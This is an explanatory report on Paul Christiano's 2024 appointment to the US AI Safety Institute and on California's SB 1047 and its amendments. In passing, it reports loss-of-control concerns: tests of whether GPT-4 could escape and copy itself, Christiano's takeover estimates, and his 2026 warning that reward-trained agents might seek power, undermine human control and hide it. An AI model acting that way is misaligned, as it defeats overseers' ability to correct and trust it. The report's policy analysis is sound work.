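# Alignment researchers and US AI governance, April to June 2024: Paul Christiano at the AI Safety Institute and California's SB 1047

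## What did US AI policy look like in early 2024, and who were the alignment researchers?

In the spring of 2024, people who worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers or users intend, became directly involved in American government policy. On 16 April, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo named the alignment researcher Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a new federal body that could test advanced AI and give advice but could not forbid anything. On 21 May, the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. The bill would have put legal duties on developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

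### Alignment and the alignment community

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 first learns by predicting text. Nothing in that process makes it helpful or honest, so developers train it further to get the behaviour they want. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that score well on that prediction. Christiano was one of the method's inventors.

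Training on human ratings works tolerably for chatbots, but alignment researchers worried about what would happen once AI systems became more capable than the people judging them. Raters cannot reliably mark down a plan they do not understand, so this training may produce a system that is good at seeming right. The most extreme concern was loss of control, in which a system pursues goals that nobody chose and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Researchers disagreed, often sharply, about how likely this was and how soon it might happen.

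The alignment community was a loose collection of researchers, writers and funders. Some worked at AI companies, some at small nonprofits, and some independently. They argued mostly in public and online: on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI started in 2009; on the Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site; on the EA Forum; and in newsletters such as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Don't Worry About the Vase*.

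The "EA" in EA Forum stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them also hold to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, since most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Alignment is an obvious cause for someone who holds both views and thinks AI might end human history. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, paid for a good deal of the research. But alignment researchers and effective altruists only partly overlapped. A person can fear losing control of AI within twenty years out of concern only for people already alive, and some researchers came to alignment through computer science and had no interest in the movement.

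### Frontier models and how to measure them

The models at issue in 2024 were frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. That description is usable in conversation but makes a poor legal definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reserved the term for models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", as the law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294*. A developer cannot know before training whether a model will meet that test.

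Lawmakers therefore used the amount of computing that goes into training, which a developer can calculate in advance. It is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. By this rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

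Both the federal government and California set their training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* describes 10^29 FLOP as 5,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Epoch AI roughly estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. So no model on the market reached the threshold when the arguments about it began. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in Epoch AI's dataset to pass it, in February 2025. Based on the trend at that time, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

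Compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. Training methods improve, so the same 10^26 operations produce a more capable model each year, and a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Defenders of the threshold argued that nobody had a better one. In his May 2024 essay *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, Mowshowitz called the threshold the best available approximation for models likely to have advanced capabilities.

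Once a model exists, its developer can test it directly with capability evaluations, which measure whether it can do a given dangerous thing rather than whether it is inclined to. Mowshowitz recounts that before GPT-4's release, OpenAI tested whether the model could help to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) found that it could not escape its data centre and copy itself elsewhere. Such tests are appealing because a model too weak to do harm is safe whatever its inclinations, which are much harder to measure. But a model that fails a test might still succeed with prompts or tools that the testers didn't try.

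By early 2024, Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy and OpenAI a preparedness framework, both built around evaluations. In each, the company said which dangerous capabilities it would test for as its models grew and what it would do if it found them, up to halting development. These were promises that the companies could later change.

A further complication was that some developers release a model's trained parameters, called open weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. This greatly benefits outside researchers and small firms, but the developer cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can train away its safeguards. In May 2024, Mowshowitz knew of only one open model that might come near 10^26 operations, a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta was still training.

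### The executive order and the AI Safety Institute

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so federal policy came from the White House. In July 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments there. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can cancel.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines "dual-use foundation models" as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are applicable across many contexts and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". LessWrong users had been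 discussing the last of these, loss of control, for more than a decade. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

The main consequence for companies was a duty to report, though they did not need permission to train or release anything. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their measures for protecting the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws. Until the Commerce Department set more precise criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report those with a theoretical capacity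 of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster at that threshold would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, but real training runs are less efficient and would need more like a month.

The order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and to help developers run their own red-team tests. By the same deadline, NIST had to start producing guidance and benchmarks for evaluating dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biology.

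AISI would do much of this. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it on 1 November 2023, while Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The department wrote in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that AISI would be part of NIST and lead the government's safety work, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". A day later, NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and civil society groups to join a consortium that would support the institute.

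The AI Safety Institute's first leaders came from outside the alignment community. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Elizabeth Kelly director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Kelly was a lawyer and White House economic adviser who had worked on the executive order, mostly on competition, privacy and workers. Tabassi was a senior NIST scientist who had led the writing of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Christiano joined in April with the second group of appointments.

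Kelly described the institute's work in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of a July event at a Washington think tank. AISI would test new models before release, publish guidance and do research, each informing the others. "We're not a regulatory organization", Kelly said. The leading developers had committed to work with AISI on tests, and the institute had just published draft guidance on preventing misuse, with seven objectives and 21 practices, all voluntary. NIST explained that the testing took place under agreements with the companies. A company could decline to sign one, and AISI did not license models and could not block a release.

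The institute also had no law of its own, so the next administration could undo what Biden's had set up. Members of Congress tried in 2024 to establish and fund it through an appropriations bill, and in 2025 Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI innovation and trustworthiness* was still urging Congress to authorise it permanently. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The institute survived, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

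### Scott Wiener's bill

Most of the leading American AI companies had their headquarters in California, so a state law could regulate them without federal action. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, openly said this was his aim. In KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, he said that Congress had "not even come close" to passing such a law.

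Senator Scott Wiener began in September 2023 with SB 294, an intent bill, which states what its author hopes to enact and invites comment but cannot become law in that form. His office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that AI labs would have to "practice responsible scaling" by testing their most advanced models for dangers, disclosing how they would respond to warning signs, and accepting liability for foreseeable harm. The state would thus turn the companies' voluntary policies into obligations. The office had consulted Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and its announcement quoted Christiano in support, seven months before his federal appointment. Christiano thought such policies could remove most of the risk while keeping almost all of the benefit.

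The full bill, SB 1047, followed on 7 February 2024. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wiener's office adopted the federal figure of 10^26 FLOP, estimated that a model of that size would cost more than $100 million to train, and promised that startups building less powerful models would have no new duties. It also proposed that the bill help write NIST's work into statute. Under the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), developers of the largest models would have had to follow applicable NIST guidance, which was optional at the federal level.

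Three organisations sponsored the bill. In California, as Micheli (2024) explains in *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*, a sponsor is usually an outside group that brought the idea or the wording for a bill and campaigns for it. The legislator whose name is on the bill is called its author, rather than its sponsor as in Congress.

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the advocacy arm of a San Francisco nonprofit. In 2023 that nonprofit had collected signatures from leading scientists and company heads for a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI.
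- Encode Justice was a youth organisation that campaigned on AI policy.
- Economic Security California Action worked on economic policy. Its director, Teri Olle, welcomed the bill mainly for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would give researchers and startups an alternative to a market with few large companies.

Only the first of these belonged to the world of alignment research.

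A California bill goes through committees and a floor vote in the chamber where it starts, then repeats the process in the other chamber. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the 40-member Senate and 41 in the 80-member Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law unsigned. The California State Assembly's *2024 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) set 24 May as the last day for a bill to leave its first chamber, 31 August as the last day for it to pass both, and 30 September as the governor's deadline. LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service, lists the steps SB 1047 took.

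| Step | Date in 2024 | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction in the Senate | 7 February | none |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | 2 April | 9–0 |
| Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 23 April | 11–0 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | 16 May | 5–0 |
| Senate floor | 21 May | 32–1 |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 18 June | 8–0 |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee | 2 July | 9–1 |
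| Assembly Appropriations Committee | 15 August | 11–3 |
| Assembly floor | 28 August | 48–16 |
| Senate agreement to the Assembly's changes | 29 August | 30–9 |
| Governor's veto | 29 September | none |

Authors and committees can amend a bill at almost any of these stages, and the legislature amended SB 1047 at least nine times between March and August. People who argued about it in April, June and August were therefore often arguing about different texts. Opposition grew from one vote against the bill on the Senate floor in May to 16 in the Assembly in August. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The last Senate vote reached that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short.

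## Why was Paul Christiano's appointment to the AI Safety Institute disputed?

People were arguing about Christiano's appointment by March 2024, several weeks before Raimondo announced it. Critics outside alignment research objected to his ties to effective altruism and his pessimism about AI. Most alignment researchers admired him, but some doubted that NIST was a sensible place for the work. Unlike SB 1047, the appointment never came to a vote, because the post was a staff job inside NIST that Raimondo could fill without Congress.

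### The job and Christiano's record

On 16 April Raimondo added five people to AISI's leadership, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano became head of AI safety. Adam Russell, an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for defence and intelligence agencies, became chief vision officer. Mara Quintero Campbell, a Commerce Department official, became acting chief operating officer and chief of staff. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, joined as senior adviser, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on AI policy at the White House, took charge of international engagement.

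Christiano's job was to design and run tests of frontier models, concentrating on "capabilities of national security concern". These tests would measure what a model could do, not whether it was aligned. He would also contribute guidance on running such tests and on making the models safer and more secure.

Christiano had a strong record for the job. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did pioneering work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped to make chatbots practical. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for theoretical research, and started a project to test companies' models from the outside. That project, which had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself, became METR.

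Christiano also had a tie to Anthropic, whose models AISI might test. The company had named him one of the five initial members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the trust gains the power, in stages, to elect most of its board. Serving on the trust while testing Anthropic's models for the government would have been a conflict of interest. Christiano resigned from the trust before he took the job, as he confirmed by email for TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

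### The reported revolt at NIST

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. Employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source claimed that the hiring had been rushed and that nobody had known about it until that day. Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself.

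The evidence for these claims was thin. VentureBeat cited at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation", but didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many staff were threatening to leave. On the EA Forum, one reader thought the sources probably didn't work there, since the article would have said so. Another replied that a source afraid of exposure might want that detail left out. A third pointed out that the story could be describing just two disgruntled people who might themselves resign. Even so, one reader put the chance that the story was broadly correct at more than 50 percent.

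When the appointment became official in April, the Ars Technica article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* still described the opposition as "rumors." (Slashdot's headline is wrong about the job, since Elizabeth Kelly ran the institute.) Some people in or near NIST were probably unhappy, but there is little evidence of a revolt.

They might also have had reasons unconnected with Christiano. On the day of VentureBeat's report, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announced that NIST would get up to $10 million to set up AISI. An EA Forum reader was surprised that the sum was so small, because they understood that Britain's equivalent would spend over £100 million in its first two years. On LessWrong, one commenter suspected that NIST staff were angry mainly because the agency had suspended valuable projects to pay for a cause that almost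 nobody there supported. The commenter gave no evidence, but a small agency would have had to find people and money for such a large new task.

Effective altruism was also already under suspicion. Its reputation had suffered badly from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 and who was by then in jail for fraud. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had complained that NIST was not being open about its planned AISI research grants. The complaint centred on a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism. A fast and secretive hire from the same circles would have raised the same concerns.

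Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who spoke to VentureBeat under his own name, had a more mixed view. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the executive order's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An EA Forum reader questioned this, with some reason, since Christiano's expertise was in AI models and knowledge of weapons would have to come from colleagues. But Kaushik also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to methodical, well-grounded measurement and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove out the agency's best people. On X he was more positive, writing that a quick hire should be celebrated because the order's deadlines required one.

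Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the whole programme. She told Ars Technica that the executive order had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios", and that Christiano's appointment followed from this. Critics who share her view think talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and loss of privacy. Replacing Christiano with another evaluator would not have met this objection, because the order directed NIST to work on dangerous capabilities.

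### What Christiano meant by "doom"

Much of the coverage repeated Christiano's estimate that the chance of "doom" shortly after the arrival of human-level AI was up to 50-50. He gave it in a 2023 interview with the Bankless podcast, which Fortune (2023) reported. In the same interview he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10 to 20 percent. People confused the two figures, so he published a breakdown on LessWrong.

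| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems stay under control, but smarter ones that they build take over later | 7% |
| No takeover, but most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| No takeover or mass death, but humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
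| **Total: humanity has irreversibly messed up its future** | **46%** |

The total covers the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and it is close to the 50-50 that Christiano had given on the podcast. He put the chance that most humans die in that period at 20 percent, with 11 percent from a takeover and 9 percent from other causes. Most people therefore survive in more than half of the futures he counted as doom.

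He also warned readers not to rely on the numbers. He said that they had half a significant figure, and that he might answer the same question with 33, 50 or 66 percent on different days. Only the 15 percent in the first row had much to do with his work, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. He assumed in his estimates that people would make realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. In a reply under the post, he guessed that without such efforts the 15 percent would rise to about 50.

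"50 percent doom" was therefore a fair description of Christiano's odds of an irreversibly bad future, but not of extinction. His estimate of a one-in-five chance that most people die was still extraordinary for a government official. Critics who called such predictions unscientific had a point, since Christiano himself said that no calibrated model produced them. But his job was to measure what models could do, and other people can repeat a well-described test whatever its designer believes about the future. His beliefs could have more influence on which dangers he chose to test for, but the executive order had already determined most of those choices.

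### The argument over NIST

LessWrong readers mostly welcomed the appointment. Their longest argument was about NIST, and it began when a commenter called the appointment promising but thought the agency badly suited to alignment research. NIST is a conservative organisation that writes standards for things people already know how to measure. Alignment research was "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet agreed on the basic questions or on what would count as an answer.

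Another commenter replied that Christiano did not seem to be joining the institute to do alignment research. In this narrower usage, alignment research means trying to make models well behaved, which is different from testing whether they can do some particular thing. The term would cover ARC's theoretical work but not METR's evaluations. The first commenter conceded the wording but didn't think it changed much. Before anyone can write a standard for testing whether a model can escape its developer's control, somebody has to work out how to test for it, and METR was still doing open-ended research on such questions.

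This seems right, because in 2024 evaluators could not yet say how much a failed test proved. A third commenter suggested that METR and Google DeepMind's evaluations team invent the tests, and that public bodies turn them into explicit standards. This would partly address the problem, and writing standards is much closer to what NIST normally does.

A physicist in the thread thought people were underrating NIST. Its laboratories do respected work in atomic physics, and metrology, the science of measurement, is subtle and creative because it forces people to worry about problems nobody has considered before. A sceptic replied that units such as the metre help engineers because they reflect laws of nature, and that nobody had found comparable laws for AI. Without such laws, NIST would probably produce vague risk levels like the biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle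 dangerous microbes. AI companies had started to copy that system, but laboratories trying to follow it still had frequent accidents.

A commenter who had written a good deal about biosecurity disputed the sceptic's example of biosafety levels. The commenter argued that the levels worked well and that the problems came from patchy regulation and oversight and a lack of transparency. The two never agreed. If the commenter was right, AISI had a different weakness from the one the sceptic had in mind, because it had no power to inspect a company or make it take precautions, however good its measurements were.

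Part of the dispute was about which agency should have been given this work, although Biden's order had already assigned it to NIST. One commenter thought the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy might have been a better choice, since the Commerce Department seldom handles anything so close to national security. Others suggested the national laboratories or DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research. But the first commenter argued that, with the decision made, people who cared about evaluations should go to NIST and help it do the work well. This is reasonable practical advice, but it gives no reason to expect that NIST would succeed.

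Several people distrusted NIST because of its work on cryptography. The agency had once approved a random number generator called Dual EC. Anyone with a certain secret key could predict its output and break the encryption that relied on it. Cryptographers widely suspect that the National Security Agency held the key. Intruders later swapped in their own key in at least one product, which let them use a back door probably meant for American spies. One commenter imagined NIST similarly rigging its AI evaluations to overlook something dangerous that an American agency was doing, and concluded that international groups should write the criteria.

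A programmer had a more ordinary complaint about NIST, which he had also made to Christiano. NIST would certify his open-source encryption library only as a ready-made executable file. Customers who needed the certified version could not compile it themselves from the public source code, so they had to trust that he had hidden nothing in the file. He asked for an exception but did not get one. The standard had made the product less secure, and an AI developer might similarly pass an official test without making its model any safer.

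Commenters were also concerned about what would happen after a test found a problem. One hoped that Christiano would not settle for voluntary commitments and would be open about the limits of responsible scaling policies. Another feared that political leaders might decide that supporting evaluations was enough and worry less about everything else. Christiano had supported SB 294, Wiener's earlier plan to write responsible scaling policies into law. The worry about voluntary commitments applied more to AISI than to him, because AISI could tell a company about a problem with its model but could do nothing more.

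### What happened afterwards

In August 2024 AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. By the end of the year, AISI and its British counterpart had published the results of pre-release tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. This was the work described in April, and the commenters who had expected evaluations rather than alignment research were right.

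One LessWrong commenter had asked how a country that changes its leaders every four or eight years could keep to a long-term strategy. AISI's survival under a new name after the change of president is a partial answer. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025, NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. CAISI later reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives. CAISI therefore gained access to more companies, but that access still depended on their agreement, much as people worried about voluntary commitments had feared.

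Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI and then reversed the decision. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. But the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the department ousted Burns four days into the job, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer (Khanna, 2026).

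By 2026, keeping a director was a more pressing problem for CAISI than the 2024 worry that NIST was too rigid for AI research. Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, noted in September that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had taken over as acting head in July. In mid-August Khanna was still complaining that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

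Christiano stayed through all of this but kept out of public view. Two years later, one reader on the LessWrong thread observed that he had stopped communicating publicly and that NIST seemed to have published nothing official under his name. Another thought that the institute had produced no high-quality alignment research or public writing, and that the job did not suit Christiano's strengths. The complaint about alignment research is a little unfair, since the job never included any. Officials also have good reasons to keep some findings about weapons and cyberattacks secret. Still, the silence makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much difference he made.

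In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organisation, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He stayed in government, and the foundation's announcement lists him as senior technical adviser at CAISI. He had started as head of AI safety, according to NIST's staff page *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), last updated in April 2024. He had given up his place on Anthropic's trust to enter government in 2024, but this time he kept both roles and agreed to recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which had been the main part of his original job.

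Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, explained the move by saying that losing control of AI had become a near-term danger. He thought AI systems might fully automate AI research within several months to several years. The improved systems could then do still more research, and six months of this might bring more algorithmic progress than the previous nine years or so. Meanwhile, developers were training AI agents to maximize reward, which might lead an agent to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done. Christiano thought recent incidents had shown this to be more than a theoretical possibility.

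He did not believe the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he thought doing so would take domestic and international coordination. But he also thought a leading company could do a lot by itself, for instance by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about how well its safeguards worked. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked outsiders to judge every developer by results they could verify.

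In 2026 Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, again as a rough statement of belief. These figures imply a risk of about 6 percent in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. They are not directly comparable with his 2023 estimates, most of which covered the period after powerful AI arrived. But his 2023 estimate of a 22 percent chance of a takeover had no end date, while the new 15 percent estimate ran only to the autumn of 2029.

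## What did SB 1047 require when the Senate passed it, and what did the June amendments change?

The California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. Wiener amended the bill on 5 June to reassure startups and open-source developers, and an Assembly committee made larger changes on 18 June. Every version would have imposed many duties on developers of a few models and none on developers of most, so people argued a good deal about which models it should cover.

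### The Senate's version

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required a company planning to train a large new model to first determine whether it would be a covered model, meaning one the bill applied to. In the Senate's version, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, or if the company could reasonably expect it to do as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much computing in 2024. The second test allowed for better training methods. If a company could get the same performance in 2027 with a third of the computing, the bill would still have applied.

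The bill counted any copy of an existing model, modified or not, as a derivative model, and left most duties with the original developer. But it set no limit on the modifications. In *Thoughts on SB 1047* (2024), the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked what would stop a company from training an existing model for ten times as long and calling the result a derivative. The original developer might then be responsible for a system that other people had mostly built, while the second company avoided the bill's requirements.

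A company training its own covered model could escape most duties by claiming a limited duty exemption. To do so it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It also had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that other people might make to the model later. A capability was hazardous if someone could use it to enable one of these harms:

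- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

The bill put no number on "mass casualties". A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, so repeating information anyone could find with a search engine was not enough. A capability could count even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring it out. Greenblatt thought the threshold for harm was somewhat too low. He would have preferred to regulate models that could, for instance, help a small team kill more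 than a million people. He found the lower threshold acceptable, partly because much more dangerous models might soon follow one that could do $500 million of damage.

A company can't test a model before training it, so to get an exemption at that stage, it had to show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable in general, than a model that already had an exemption or a smaller one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. It then had to certify this under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. The company would not be penalized for an honest mistake if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model.

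This route suited companies behind the leaders. Greenblatt expected perhaps three companies at a time to be training models that might be stronger than any already exempt. Before training such a model, a company had to protect it from theft, even by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down. The company also had to write and follow a safety and security protocol that described its planned tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms.

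After training, the company ran its tests. If it could now rule out hazardous capabilities, it could claim the exemption. Otherwise it had to add safeguards before release and make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace any resulting harm to the model and its user. If the risk was still unreasonable, it could not release the model. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year, and the company had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of the model's weights. Greenblatt concluded that the bill in effect prohibited open weights for models with hazardous capabilities, since users could remove any safeguards. A developer could still openly release a model of any size that lacked hazardous capabilities.

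A developer without an exemption would also have had to implement all relevant guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division, and the industry's best practices. AISI was part of NIST, so a company that ignored AISI's advice could have broken California law.

The bill gave enforcement to the state's Attorney General, who could sue a developer for damages and civil penalties. The penalty could be up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later violations. A court could also order a company to delete a model, but only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

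### Wiener's open letter

The day before the Senate vote, Wiener (2024) tried to calm the critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He promised a town hall and said more than three months remained for amendments. He was already considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models, and he wanted startups and academics to be certain that they would face no new requirements.

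He also listed stricter ideas that "major voices in the AI space" had promoted and he had rejected. One was automatic liability, under which a developer would pay for any damage its model caused, however careful the developer had been. Another would have required developers to get a state licence before releasing a frontier model. He had also refused to let members of the public sue developers under the bill. He thought the Attorney General, with limited resources, would sue sparingly.

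Some of his corrections were right. Critics had claimed that developers could go to prison for training a model, but the bill's only criminal penalty was for perjury, which means deliberately lying to the state. His assurance that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models" was less accurate, because the Senate's text prohibited developers from training or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would have been more accurate to say that developers didn't need the state's permission. They judged the risk themselves, and the Attorney General could challenge that judgment later.

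### Wiener's amendments of 5 June

Wiener announced the main changes at his town hall. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* dates the town hall to 30 May and describes pressure from startups and a hint from Governor Newsom that he would veto anything that over-regulated AI. Wiener told the audience he wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The table compares the Senate's version with his amendments and the Assembly committee's.

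| | Senate, 21 May | Wiener, 5 June | Assembly privacy committee, 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | Over 10^26 FLOP, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing | The same, but the state could change the FLOP figure from 2027 |
| Fine-tuning that ends derivative status | No limit | Over 25% of the original training compute | 3 × 10^25 FLOP, adjustable from 2027 |
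| Copies to shut down | Those in any person's control, read literally | Those the original developer or a computing cluster's operator controls | Those the developer controls |
| Limited duty exemption | Developer must reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Developer must give reasonable assurance that there is none | Abolished |
| NIST guidance | Developer must implement it | Developer must implement it | Developer must consider it |
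| Certificate from an accredited auditor | Optional | Optional | Required from 2028 |

The most disputed change was to the definition of a covered model. Wiener dropped the test of similar performance, and a model now had to both pass the FLOP test and use computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had roughly estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, or $110 million on A100s, an older chip. At the lower price, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $84 million, so the Senate's version covered it and the June version did not. At the higher price, it would cost $132 million and both versions covered it.

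This change dismayed Mowshowitz, who argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that replacing "or" with "and" had reversed the bill's direction. The Senate's version would have covered smaller and smaller models as training methods improved, while the new one would let developers train larger models without being covered as computing got cheaper. At Clark's figure of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, the effective threshold was already about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and if the price halved it would be nearly 2.9 × 10^26. The $100 million threshold would also rise with inflation from 2026. Mowshowitz expected the cost of 10^26 FLOP to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024, and Clark expected the next generation of chips to cut it much further.

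Mowshowitz was right about the direction of the change, but the practical loss was probably small, as he partly conceded. The leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and a company well behind them could have claimed an exemption anyway. Alignment researchers disagreed about the test that Wiener had dropped. Before the amendments, Greenblatt had recommended removing it because developers can game benchmarks and a simple FLOP threshold would cause less fear and confusion. He accepted the risk that a model trained with only 10^25 FLOP might one day be dangerous.

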